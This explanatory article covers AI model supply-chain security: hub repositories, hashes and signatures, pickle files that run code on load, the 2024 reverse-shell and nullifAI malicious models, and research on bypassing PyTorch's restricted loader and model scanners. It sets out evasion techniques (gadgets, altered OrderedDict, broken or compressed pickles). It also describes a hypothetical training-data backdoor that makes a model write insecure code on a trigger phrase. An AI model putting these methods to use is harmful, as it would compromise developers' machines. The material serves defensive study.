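# Integrity of the AI model supply chain: model hubs, file formats, signatures and provenance

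## How models are shared and what can go wrong on the way

A trained AI model is a large collection of numbers called weights, which software stores in arrays called tensors. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the model gives useful output. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and modify it. A person who does this relies on many strangers: whoever collected the training data, whoever trained the model, perhaps someone else who converted it to another format, the operators of the site that distributes the files, and the programmers who wrote the software that opens them. Together they make up the model's supply chain.

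Most published models are shared through a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. The largest is Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company that runs it for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote that the site has more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and 18 million users. The purchase has not closed. Fortune (2026) reported, from a regulatory filing, that it was expected to close in the first half of 2027. That was still the target on 4 December, subject to regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

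The US Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face deal would give it control over one of the main routes by which AI models reach their users, and whether it could use the hub to disadvantage its rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the hub will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia hardware. Users also have to trust a hub's owner with security, because it stores the files, keeps the record of who uploaded them and determines which version a visitor receives. The owner can also see what visitors download. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* quotes an analyst who expects Nvidia to learn which models and datasets are gaining ground weeks before this appears in the news.

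Each model or dataset on the hub has its own repository, a folder with a version history. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes these repositories as Git-based, Git being the system most programmers use to track changes to source code. Each saved change is a commit, and the owner can look back through all of them. Unlike source code, model files are binary and range from gigabytes to, in a few cases, terabytes, as Hugging Face's *Xet* explains. Reviewers can't check a model by reading it before they run it, as they can with a program, because nobody can tell from ten billion weights what the model will do.

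### One download from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to run google/gemma-3-1b-it, a small chat model from Google. Here, "google" is the account and "gemma-3-1b-it" is the repository. She writes one line of Python that passes the full name to the `from_pretrained` function in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models.

The library turns the name into an address on the hub and requests the newest version, because she didn't specify a revision. According to Hugging Face's *Downloading files*, a revision can be a branch (a line of versions that moves forward as the owner adds commits), a tag (a label that the owner attaches to one version) or a commit hash (a long identifier that belongs to exactly one version). The library keeps a local copy to save time, but Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that if the owner has since changed the file and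 she asks for the latest version, the library downloads the changed file. The same line of code can therefore load a different model from one day to the next. Fixing the download to one exact version by its hash is called pinning.

The files the developer receives include the configuration, a short text file with facts such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The Transformers library contains Python code for many architectures (an architecture is the skeleton of a model without its weights). According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library uses the configuration file to choose the right code. So a file written by a stranger determines which code runs on her machine, although the choice is normally limited to code that Transformers already includes.

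The skeleton needs weights, which come from a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment. For example, google-bert/bert-base-uncased is a checkpoint for BERT, an older language model architecture. Saving a checkpoint turns objects in a computer's memory into bytes on a disk, which is called serialization. The developer's machine must reverse this to load the checkpoint, which is called deserialization, and the risk depends heavily on the format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the formats into two groups. Data-based formats accept only values that fit a fixed scheme. They include safetensors, which stores tensors and a plain description of them, and GGUF, a single-file format popular for running models locally. Code-based formats also accept instructions for rebuilding objects. The most common is pickle, Python's general serialization format, whose files are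 small programs that run when loaded.

Transformers uses safetensors files where a repository has them, but many repositories still contain pickle files. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were less than a year old at the end of June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%). OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM were among the publishers. A repository can hold the same weights in both formats, so the share of downloads that run a pickle file is probably lower than the share of repositories that offer one.

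When a developer saves a model larger than 50 gigabytes, the Transformers library by default splits it into several files, called shards, and writes an index that maps each tensor's name to the shard that holds it. Checking one shard does not verify the others, and the index also needs checking because it determines which shard supplies each part of the model.

A language model computes with numbers, so the developer also loads a tokenizer from the repository. The tokenizer contains a vocabulary and rules for splitting text into pieces (tokens) and giving each piece a number. A chat model usually also needs a chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the exact text to be tokenized, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. Neither file contains weights, but anyone who edits either one changes the model's input and therefore its answers.

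Some repositories include their own Python code for architectures that the Transformers library does not include. The library runs this code only if the developer sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Hugging Face scans every repository for malware, but it still tells users to take extra precautions with this code and to load the model from a specific commit so that the code cannot change after they have reviewed it.

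Finally, a part of the software called the loader opens the files and rebuilds the model from them. It creates the model's empty structure, puts each tensor in its place and moves the result to the graphics processor. The developer can now type a question. She named only one repository, but her machine has processed perhaps a dozen files, and at least one of them may have been a program.

### What a hash proves

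A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length number, called a hash, from a file of any size. SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba5fb0a30e, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db32271fe25. The two words differ by a single bit on disk, but their hashes show no resemblance. The same bytes always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. Trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

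If the developer noted the hash of a weights file last month, downloads the file again today and gets the same 64 digits, the two files are identical, bit for bit. The hash would have changed if a faulty disk had corrupted the file or an attacker had altered one weight out of a billion.

The hub stores large files outside the Git repository and leaves a small pointer file in place of each one, containing the large file's SHA-256 hash, as Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* describes. Git then computes its own hashes for each small file, including the pointers, for the list of files in each folder, and for the whole commit. Changing a single weight changes the file's SHA-256 hash, and therefore the pointer, the folder list and the commit hash. A 40-digit commit hash is therefore enough to pin many gigabytes of weights along with the configuration, the tokenizer and the template.

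The downloaded files are stored on the developer's disk under names taken from the same hashes. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that these are SHA-1 hashes for the small files that Git tracks and SHA-256 hashes for the large ones. The hub supplies the names, so she has to recompute the hashes to be sure of what is on the disk. SHA-1 is the weaker function, and researchers have known since 2017 how to produce two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest publisher could use this to prepare a harmless file and a harmful one that share a hash, but it does not help an outsider match the hash of a file that someone else has already published.

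Whether a hash check detects a replaced file depends on where the reference hash came from. If an intruder takes over the publisher's account and uploads a new weights file, the hub computes a new hash and displays it beside the file. A developer who checks the file against that hash will find that it matches. Only someone who recorded the earlier hash will notice the change. Pinning protects people for the same reason, but a developer who pins a bad version keeps it.

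A hash also depends on a file's bytes, not on the model's behaviour. Saving the same weights as safetensors instead of pickle changes the hash completely, even though the model gives the same answers. Many people run copies that a third party has converted or compressed, and they cannot use the original publisher's hash to check those copies.

### Four questions about one file

People can mean different things when they call a model "verified". There are four questions to ask about a download, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

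Are these the bytes that the publisher released? This is the question of integrity, and a hash from a reliable place settles it.

Checking a model's authenticity means establishing who published its files. The account name on a hub is some evidence, but anyone can open an account with a plausible name, and attackers can steal a real one. A signature is better evidence. It is a cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for these exact bytes, so it also checks integrity, because verification fails if anyone has changed the file. A developer who downloads the model still has to find out whether the key belongs to the publisher she has in mind.

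A model's provenance is how its publisher made it, including the data, training code and machines used, and any earlier model it started from. A publisher can describe this in a provenance attestation, a signed statement of how, where and from what inputs a file was made. Its reliability depends on the person or system that signed it.

A model file can be unsafe in two ways. It might run commands on the developer's computer as it loads, or it might load normally but contain a model that behaves badly.

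A file can pass checks of integrity, authenticity and provenance and still be unsafe. Suppose a university group trains a model on millions of pages from the public web, unaware that a stranger wrote a few hundred of them to teach models to recommend insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears in the request. The group publishes the weights, signs them and attaches a complete and accurate account of the training run. A developer who downloads the model finds that the hash matches, the signature belongs to the university and the attestation describes every dataset correctly, but the model still writes insecure code when a request contains the phrase. More crudely, a criminal can upload malware under his own account, sign it with his own key and truthfully record how he built it, and the file will pass the same checks.

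An anonymous copy of a good model, with no signature or history, may be harmless, but the developer has no way to know that.

Arithmetic on bytes and keys can give a clear answer about a model's integrity and authenticity, but not about its safety. A scanner, which is a program that inspects a model file, usually without loading it, can look for harmful instructions. Testers can question the model, but they can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and the group's model would behave normally on every input that lacked the phrase.

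### Where an attacker can step in

A backdoor, like the one in the university's model, is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Anyone who can add to or edit the training data can plant one, and so can anyone who can change the training code, without touching the data. Hashes and signatures don't reveal either kind of tampering, because the publisher computes them after training, over weights that already contain the backdoor.

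An attacker can alter a model's weights directly or train them a little further, then upload the result as the original. If the file format can contain executable code, whoever made the file can run commands on every machine that loads it. Exploiting repository names is easier, since an attacker can take a name one letter away from a famous one, or a name its first owner has given up, and developers may download the attacker's files by mistake. An intruder in the hub could replace both a file and the hash displayed beside it. A flaw in the loader can let a file that should contain only data, such as a configuration file, run code. The loader also depends on software packages maintained by strangers, so an attacker who compromises one of those packages can reach the developer's machine without touching the model.

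## The 2024 reverse-shell model: how a pickle file runs code

In February 2024 the software security company JFrog described a model on Hugging Face that could give an attacker control of the computer that loaded it. The repository, baller423/goober2, belonged to a new account and contained a checkpoint for PyTorch, the most popular library for building and training models. JFrog scanned new uploads several times a day. Its report *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* explains how these scans flagged the file and what its payload (the attacker's code) would have done.

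The payload was a short Python program that ran when someone loaded the checkpoint. It opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to an outside address that gives the person at the other end a command line, in this case PowerShell on Windows or a Unix shell on other systems. Firewalls usually block incoming connections from strangers, but many allow outgoing connections like this one. The person at the other end can then run commands with all the permissions of the user who loaded the model, and can read that user's files and copy their passwords and access keys.

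After excluding false alarms, JFrog judged that about 100 models on the hub contained harmful payloads. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about 95% of the flagged models were built with PyTorch and the rest with TensorFlow Keras. JFrog also found many files that ran code only as a demonstration, such as opening the calculator on a Mac. It attributed most of these to researchers and to people hoping for a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw.

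It is hard to tell whether goober2 was a security researcher or an attacker. The payload connected to an address on KREONET, a South Korean network for universities and research institutes. After the model disappeared from the hub, JFrog found copies of the payload that connected to other addresses. One was in star23/baller13, whose description warned people not to download it, which an attacker would be unlikely to do. But the payload worked and connected to a real address, and JFrog argued that this broke a basic rule of security research.

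JFrog investigated further with a honeypot, an isolated machine set up to attract an attacker. It put fake secrets and common data science tools on the machine and let it connect to the attacker's server. Nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day. This is consistent with either a researcher who only wanted to count connections or a criminal who recognised the trap. Users reported another of star23's models as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. The reports show only that people had noticed the payload, though JFrog took them as a sign that these users were victims. Nobody has established who uploaded the models or whether anyone ever used one to take over a machine.

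### How the pickle machine works

PyTorch's `torch.save` function usually writes a checkpoint as a ZIP archive, which `torch.load` reads back. The archive stores the tensors' numbers in separate files, alongside a pickle file containing instructions, called opcodes, for rebuilding the model. A small interpreter inside Python, the pickle virtual machine, executes these opcodes one after another.

The machine keeps its work on a stack, adding new items to the top and normally taking items from the top. Most opcodes are harmless. They put a number or text on the stack, or gather several items into a list. When the machine reaches the STOP opcode, it finishes and returns the top item, which is the loaded object.

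Qin and colleagues say the opcodes that matter for security are those that import, invoke or alter objects. GLOBAL reads two names from the file, a module (a unit of Python code) and an object inside it, then imports that object and puts it on the stack. STACK_GLOBAL does the same with names already on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. BUILD updates an existing object with stored values, and SETITEM writes an entry into a dictionary, Python's table of keys and values.

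The following pickle is complete and harmless. It is 31 bytes long, and all it does is print the word "hello".

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 2 | Notes that the file uses version 2 of the format | (empty) |
| GLOBAL builtins print | Imports Python's print function | print |
| BINUNICODE hello | Adds a piece of text | print, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a list of arguments | print, ("hello",) |
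| REDUCE | Calls print, so "hello" appears on the screen, and adds the result | None |
| STOP | Returns the top item and ends | (empty) |

Loading the file gives the user None, Python's value for "nothing", because the print function has nothing to return. Python prints the word while it loads the file, before the user can inspect the result. She doesn't have to run a model or use the result for this to happen.

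GLOBAL imports whatever the two names refer to, and REDUCE calls it, so the names could refer to the function that passes commands to the operating system instead of print. A pickle contains only a function's name, so the function must already exist on the victim's computer. But every copy of Python comes with functions that run text as code, so an attacker can store a whole program in the file as text.

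A checkpoint that returned None instead of a model would make people suspicious, so attackers add their instructions to a working checkpoint. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) modified 1,000 popular text-generation models from Hugging Face in this way for each of three attacks. They kept a modified file only if the model still loaded without an error and the payload ran.

The opcodes that alter objects can also do harm, because they can reach objects outside the model. Python keeps a table of numbered shortcuts for imports, and some opcodes import by number alone. Qin and colleagues showed that a pickle can first use SETITEM to change Python's records of these shortcuts, so that a harmless-looking number leads to a dangerous function. An inspector has to follow every earlier change to know what such an opcode will import.

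### Why a model file needs to call functions

Pickle can save almost any Python object, including objects of classes that programmers define themselves. A class is a template for objects of one kind. It can specify how to rebuild its objects through a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments for it. When someone saves an object, pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When someone loads the file, pickle calls the function with those arguments and uses the result as the rebuilt object.

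*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small made-up library that stores a tensor's weights in a separate file. The tensor's `__reduce__` method returns the file's name and a function that reads weights from a file. Loading the pickle calls the function with that name and rebuilds the tensor. PyTorch rebuilds real tensors in a similar way, using its own functions. Even the simplest PyTorch checkpoint calls functions as it loads, so a loader that refused every call could not open it.

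An attacker writes a class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function of his choice, then saves an object of that class as usual. JFrog thought goober2's uploader had done this. The file stores only the function's name and arguments, so the victim doesn't need a copy of the attacker's class. Researchers have publicly warned about this kind of attack since 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues.

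### PyTorch's restricted loader

A loader has to allow some calls, so the practical defence is to restrict which ones. In 2022, PyTorch added a `weights_only` option to `torch.load` that does this by running the file on PyTorch's own version of the pickle machine. According to the comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, GLOBAL then looks up the name it reads in a short allowlist instead of searching Python for it. The allowlist contains mainly PyTorch's tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and OrderedDict, a standard Python dictionary that remembers the order of its entries. BUILD works only on a few approved types, and the opcode that appends items works only on lists. When this machine reaches the second line of the table above, it finds no entry for print and stops with an error before REDUCE can call anything.

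The option was originally off by default. PyTorch changed that in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 according to *Weekly Project News*. PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced the change in *BC-Breaking Change*, which mentioned a recent case at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, where an intern had attacked large training runs, partly by planting code in checkpoints. The change would have protected people from most of the malicious models found so far. Pradhan and colleagues tested the restricted loader on 85 malicious models that an earlier study, MalHug, had collected from Hugging Face, and it blocked all of them.

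The protection also blocks some harmless models. Files of plain tensors load as before, but a file that contains a whole model object, including its code structure, now fails to load unless the user turns the protection off. To load arrays from NumPy, a common library for numerical work, the user has to add the array class to the allowlist. The error message helps with this, but the user has to judge whether the class is safe.

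Kellas and colleagues measured how often this happens in the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. They used a tool called Fickling to list the functions and classes in each file without running it. In 219 of the 1,426 repositories that the tool could analyze (15.4%), at least one file used a function or class outside the allowlist. People downloaded these 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. The problem is smaller for language models, whose checkpoints tend to be plain collections of tensors. In the *ShadowPickle* tests, the restricted loader refused 54 of 3,000 harmless text-generation models.

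Some libraries deal with the refusals by switching the protection off for all their users. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its loading function because its models use classes that PyTorch doesn't approve. One Flair model, which picks out names of people and places in English text, has more than a million downloads. Anyone who loads it with Flair's function runs pickle without restrictions, whatever PyTorch's default is, and may never learn that the setting exists.

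### Ways past the restricted loader

In April 2025, security researcher Ji'an Zhou reported that a malicious file could run commands even with `weights_only` on. His advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, says PyTorch's documentation had described the option as safe, so careful users were relying on it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected.

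PyTorch can still open checkpoints in an old format based on tar, a type of archive. The fault was in its code for that format, not in the allowlist. That code had no restricted mode, so `torch.load` loaded such files without the restrictions, as Alexander Lent explained in a comment on Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), a bug report for the Linux distribution Fedora. PyTorch 2.6 checks for this case and refuses the file. This fix was already available when the flaw became public, but Fedora 42 still shipped an affected version at the end of December 2025, when Lent proposed a patch.

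Zhou is also credited with finding a second flaw, which became public in January 2026. PyTorch's early restrictions covered GLOBAL, BUILD and the append opcodes, but not SETITEM. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes how a malicious checkpoint could apply SETITEM to something other than a dictionary and so corrupt the program's memory. A checkpoint could also declare a different amount of tensor data than it contained. Attackers can sometimes use memory corruption to take control of the program, although that is much harder than naming a function and calling it. PyTorch fixed both problems in version 2.10.

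The bypass that Pradhan and colleagues published in July 2026 has no fix yet, but it requires more of the victim, who must first install a package written by the attacker. The restricted loader approves OrderedDict by name, then uses whatever the machine has under that name. The attacker's Python package replaces OrderedDict with an altered copy that runs any text it receives as code. The attacker uploads the package to PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install software, and tells people to install it in the model's description. When the victim loads the checkpoint, it calls OrderedDict with the code as text, and the loader allows the call.

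Pradhan and colleagues tested this on PyTorch 2.9.1 with 1,000 modified models. The loader rejected only 39, because those files happened to end in a way that made the payload break the rule about BUILD. When the team moved the payload earlier in the file, the loader rejected none. Their other two attacks used functions that were not on the allowlist, and the loader rejected all 2,000 of those files.

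The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a user who installs an attacker's package has already let the attacker's code onto their machine, and the attacker hardly needs the model. The model does help hide the attack, since the checkpoint contains only approved names and a scanner that examines it by itself finds nothing unusual. Instructions to install extra packages are fairly rare among popular language models. Pradhan and colleagues found a list of required packages in 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories.

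Pradhan and colleagues also wrote a fix. Before the loader trusts a standard module, such as the one that contains OrderedDict, it checks which folder the module came from and flags the file if that folder is the one for third-party packages. With this check, the loader caught all 3,000 malicious files and refused no more harmless ones than before. They wrote that they would report the attacks to PyTorch, which does not appear to have responded publicly. PyTorch had added a section on the limits of `weights_only` to its security policy in October 2025, before this work came out.

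This protection therefore requires both a current version of PyTorch and the right setting. A model's instructions to turn that setting off or install an unfamiliar package deserve as much suspicion as the model file.

### An allowlist for each library

PyTorch uses the same allowlist for every model, so the list is too short for models from the flair library and longer than a simple model needs. PickleBall, a system by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate allowlist for each software library.

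The user gives PickleBall the library's source code and the name of the class that represents a model. PickleBall reads the code without running it and lists the types of everything a model object can contain, then everything those parts can contain, and so on until it finds no new types. For each type, it finds the functions that pickle would need to rebuild an object, including any that a `__reduce__` method returns. These classes and functions form the policy. When the user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle machine and blocks everything outside the policy. It produced a policy that let flair's name-finding model load safely, without anyone having to go through the library by hand.

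Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for the test, and on 252 harmless ones. PickleBall stopped every malicious payload and made loading about 2.6% slower, but 51 of the harmless models (20.2%) failed to load. PyTorch's restricted loader opened 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall.

Of the 51 models that would not load, 36 belonged to the YOLO family, which finds objects in images. Qin and colleagues explain that these models failed because their files rebuild parts of the model with customised or risky functions such as `getattr`, which fetches any named part of an object. Adding `getattr` to the allowlist would let the models load, but it would also let an attacker get from an approved object to functions that the policy leaves out. An allowlist of names can't separate the two uses, because both call the same function with different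 arguments.

Even under a strict policy, Kellas and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker could try to combine the allowed functions into something harmful, though this takes far more skill than calling an arbitrary function. Someone also has to prepare a policy for every library. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their tests for this reason, saying that it would not scale to hubs with millions of models.

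### How much pickle is left

Pickle is going out of use for new models, but it remains very common among the models people download. Kellas and colleagues looked at all 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025, and found pickle files in about 44.9% of them. People downloaded from those repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month. Qin and colleagues found a share of 9.3% in 2026, but the two studies counted different things, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that pickle use collapsed in little more than a year.

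Qin and colleagues included only repositories less than a year old, so their figure reflects the habits of recent publishers. Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age, so a popular model from 2019 added to their total every month but was too old for Qin's later study. Old models also account for a large share of downloads. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories offered only pickle files.

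The 2.1 billion figure counts all downloads from repositories that contain a pickle file, even when the user didn't download that file. About 1.7 billion came from repositories that also offered safetensors files, which the Transformers library prefers. Repositories that offered only pickle had a little over 400 million downloads a month. The number of pickle files people loaded was probably closer to 400 million than to 2.1 billion.

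The studies also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions. Qin and colleagues first found 10,125 suspected files by name, then checked them using Hugging Face's scan results or their own tests, and found that 580 did not need pickle. Counting by name therefore overstates the number of pickle files somewhat, but far too little to explain the gap between 44.9% and 9.3%.

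Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software. Switching has become easier because `torch.load` in PyTorch 2.13 can open safetensors files directly. Even so, the 929 recent repositories in Qin and colleagues' study contained 9,544 pickle-based files, and the most popular of these, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

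## The nullifAI models: what file scanners catch and miss

JFrog found goober2 because its scanner flagged the file. A year later, two similar models were on Hugging Face with no warning shown. The software security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced the discovery on 6 February and named the technique nullifAI. One repository was glockr1/ballr7, and the other had a name that was mostly zeros. Both contained a reverse shell for Windows and other systems.

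ReversingLabs found two weaknesses in PickleScan, the program that Hugging Face used to check pickle files. PyTorch normally packs a checkpoint as a ZIP archive, but the nullifAI files were compressed with 7z instead, which is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. PyTorch's `torch.load` could not open them, so a victim would have had to unpack the archive and load the pickle file inside.

The pickle files were also broken shortly after the payload, which came at the start. To find out whether the damage alone could hide a payload, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle that wrote a short text file to disk. PickleScan gave the expected warning. After the team added one stray byte near the end, PickleScan reported an error but did not flag the dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error when loading the broken pickle, but only after writing the text file.

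Python's pickle machine executes each opcode as it reaches it, so an error late in the file cannot undo the opcodes already executed. PickleScan instead checked first that the whole file was valid, and looked for dangerous functions only if it was.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to recognise threats in broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models were probably tests of a new technique, since they did not imitate any popular model. However, the models' reverse shells contained a real outside address.

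### The scanners on Hugging Face

Hugging Face repeats its malware scan each time someone uploads a new version of a file. In July 2026 Pradhan and colleagues listed five scanners whose results it shows:

- PickleScan, which Hugging Face built with Microsoft.
- Guardian, from the AI security company Protect AI, which has worked with Hugging Face since October 2024.
- JFrog's model scanner.
- ClamAV, a free antivirus program.
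- VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through dozens of antivirus programs.

Antivirus programs, which were designed for ordinary malware, are the weakest of the five on model files. Cisco says ClamAV can now detect dangerous code in common PyTorch and pickle files. But Pradhan and colleagues' comparison included a public demonstration file that simply passes a command to the operating system, and neither ClamAV nor VirusTotal flagged it.

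### Static and dynamic scanning

A static scanner inspects a file without running it. It disassembles the pickle's bytes into a readable list of opcodes, then collects the name of everything the file would import. For the 31-byte pickle that prints "hello", the only name is Python's print function. The scanner then compares the names with its lists.

ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, uses a denylist. It passes a file unless it finds a function known to be dangerous, such as `eval`, which runs text as code. Fickling, made by Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and flags a file that imports anything not on it. The company's *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) notes that Hugging Face puts a small tag beside files that its scanners flag as unsafe. PickleScan uses both kinds of list. When an import is on neither, Hugging Face labels the file "caution" and leaves the decision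 to the user. The site displays each pickle file's imports to help with this, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*.

A dynamic scanner loads the model in an isolated environment and records the resulting requests to the operating system. ModelTracer, for example, checks for requests to start another program. An attacker can get past a denylist of function names by using an obscure Python function to start a program, but ModelTracer can still detect the request to the operating system. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, it caught 2,681 of 3,000 malicious files and flagged none of 3,000 harmless ones.

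Dynamic scanning takes more computing power, and it needs a secure place to run files that may be malicious. It also shows only what happened during one run. Scanners often run on virtual machines, so a payload can check for one and do nothing if it finds it. A payload can also make only requests that every program makes. ModelTracer missed payloads that only read a system file and printed its contents, because reading and writing were not on its list of suspicious requests.

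### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

The nullifAI models went unflagged because PickleScan could not read files that Python would start to run. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) used a system they called PickleCloak to search systematically for similar differences between what scanners can read and what Python will run. They traced the code in five popular Python libraries from the function that loads a model to the point where the library runs a pickle, and found 22 routes. Depending on the route, the library may first unpack a ZIP or tar archive, decompress the file, or open one archive inside another.

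The team made a malicious file for each route. Each file carried a payload that any scanner should recognise: a direct call to the function that passes commands to the operating system. They tested the free versions of PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's own PickleScan service and Protect AI's online scanner. All four missed the payload on 19 of the 22 routes. The scanners never reached the function's name, so a longer denylist would not have helped.

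Some of these routes are easy to use. Joblib, a library for saving Python objects, has an ordinary option to compress the files it saves. It decompresses them on loading, but the scanners did not recognise the compressed files as pickles.

Liu and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the scanners' code that could end a scan early. They found nine, and seven of these let a malicious file past all four scanners. Six came from Python's standard ZIP library, which the scanners use to open archives. PyTorch's own ZIP reader accepts some irregular archives that the standard library rejects.

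Software makers responded to the findings in different ways. The developers of Keras, a library for building models, closed one of the routes. The developers of TorchServe, which runs PyTorch models on servers, said the route in their software was an intended feature. Nvidia closed one route in its NeMo library but put off a decision on another for a year because it could not fix it without making the software unusable.

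Many of the gaps are still open. In 2026 Qin and colleagues rebuilt seven of the malicious files, one for PyTorch and six for Joblib, and PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling could not scan any of them. A hub or company can partly protect itself by treating any file its scanner cannot read as unsafe, so that a failed scan is not mistaken for a clean result.

### Dangerous functions that are not on the denylist

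Only a few Python functions run commands directly, and every denylist includes them. But thousands of other functions call one another, and some eventually pass their input to one of those few. An attacker who finds such a function, which security researchers call a gadget, can use it instead.

PickleCloak searched for gadgets in Python's built-in libraries and in NumPy, SymPy and Pandas, three libraries that many AI developers have installed. It first followed the data through each function to see whether a caller could control what reached a dangerous function. This reduced 1,805 candidates to 447. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote code to exploit each remaining candidate, and PickleCloak ran the code to test it. After some work by hand, the team had 133 usable gadgets. About half could run any code the attacker chose, and most of the others could read or write files.

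Protect AI's scanner did best but still missed 89% of the gadgets, and the other three missed nearly all of them. Protect AI paid the team $6,000 in bounties and updated its scanner. But a year later, Pradhan and colleagues tested 57 of the PickleCloak files on free scanners. PickleScan caught only 7 and ModelScan caught none. Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loader caught all 57, because their allowlists did not include the functions.

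Hugging Face's service lists these functions among the imports, but Liu and colleagues doubt that this helps much. Many harmless models also import unfamiliar functions, so users get used to the warnings and stop reading them. Even a careful user would struggle to spot the gadgets, because many have harmless-sounding names.

### When an approved name leads to something else

An allowlist stops unfamiliar functions, but it lets through anything with an approved name. The strongest of the three *ShadowPickle* attacks exploits this with an altered copy of OrderedDict. The other two call functions from little-known packages or from a code file supplied with the model.

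Pradhan and colleagues tested their 1,000 malicious files for each attack on four free scanners as well as PyTorch's restricted loader.

| Program | Caught, OrderedDict attack (of 1,000) | Caught, other two attacks (of 2,000) | Harmless files flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 39 | 2,000 | 54 |
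| ModelTracer | 821 | 1,860 | 0 |

The OrderedDict attack escaped detection in 3,140 of 5,000 tests, the 63% evasion rate the paper reports. This average combines very different results. Fickling caught every attack, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless files, so a warning from it is weak evidence that a file is malicious. When the team added PyTorch's approved names to Fickling's allowlist to reduce these false alarms, the number of harmless files flagged fell to 2,374, but Fickling then missed all 1,000 files with the OrderedDict attack. It caught them again only when the team also made it check whether Python's standard modules had been replaced.

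The zeros in the last column make PickleScan and ModelScan look better than they are, because the team picked harmless models that had already passed Hugging Face's scanners, which include versions of both programs.

Pradhan and colleagues also tested the five scanners on Hugging Face, bringing the total to ten. To avoid putting thousands of malicious files on a public site, they uploaded only a few examples, with clear warnings. PickleScan passed the OrderedDict attack but marked the other two as suspicious because it did not know the functions. The other four scanners passed all three attacks. They also report that the attacks got past three more hubs, but GitHub and ModelScope have no scanner for models, and OpenCSG's scanner did not scan the files.

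Trying to disguise the payload made it easier to catch. Two of the ten scanners flagged a plain version of the OrderedDict attack, but five flagged a version that used a code-scrambling tool, which was itself an unfamiliar import.

### DITTO: checking what a function is used for

A list of names cannot separate harmless uses of a function such as `getattr` from harmful ones, so Qin and colleagues designed DITTO, a scanner that checks how a file uses each function.

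DITTO starts loading the model with the user's usual software, such as PyTorch. That software unpacks the archive, so DITTO gets the same pickle that the user's computer would run. Just before the pickle runs, DITTO takes over and works through the opcodes itself. When the file tries to import or call a function that is not on PyTorch's allowlist, DITTO doesn't run it. It records the function and its input, puts in a placeholder for the result, and carries on.

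The full record can be long, so DITTO keeps only the steps connected to a suspicious function. For one malicious model, this reduced 258 steps to two, which together showed `eval` running code from the file. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then assesses whether the remaining steps look like a normal part of rebuilding a model.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. They called this collection PickleBench, the same name that Pradhan and colleagues had given to an unrelated collection. Pradhan and colleagues made their malicious files by adding payloads to real models. Most of Qin and colleagues' malicious files came from earlier studies, and many of those had been uploaded to Hugging Face.

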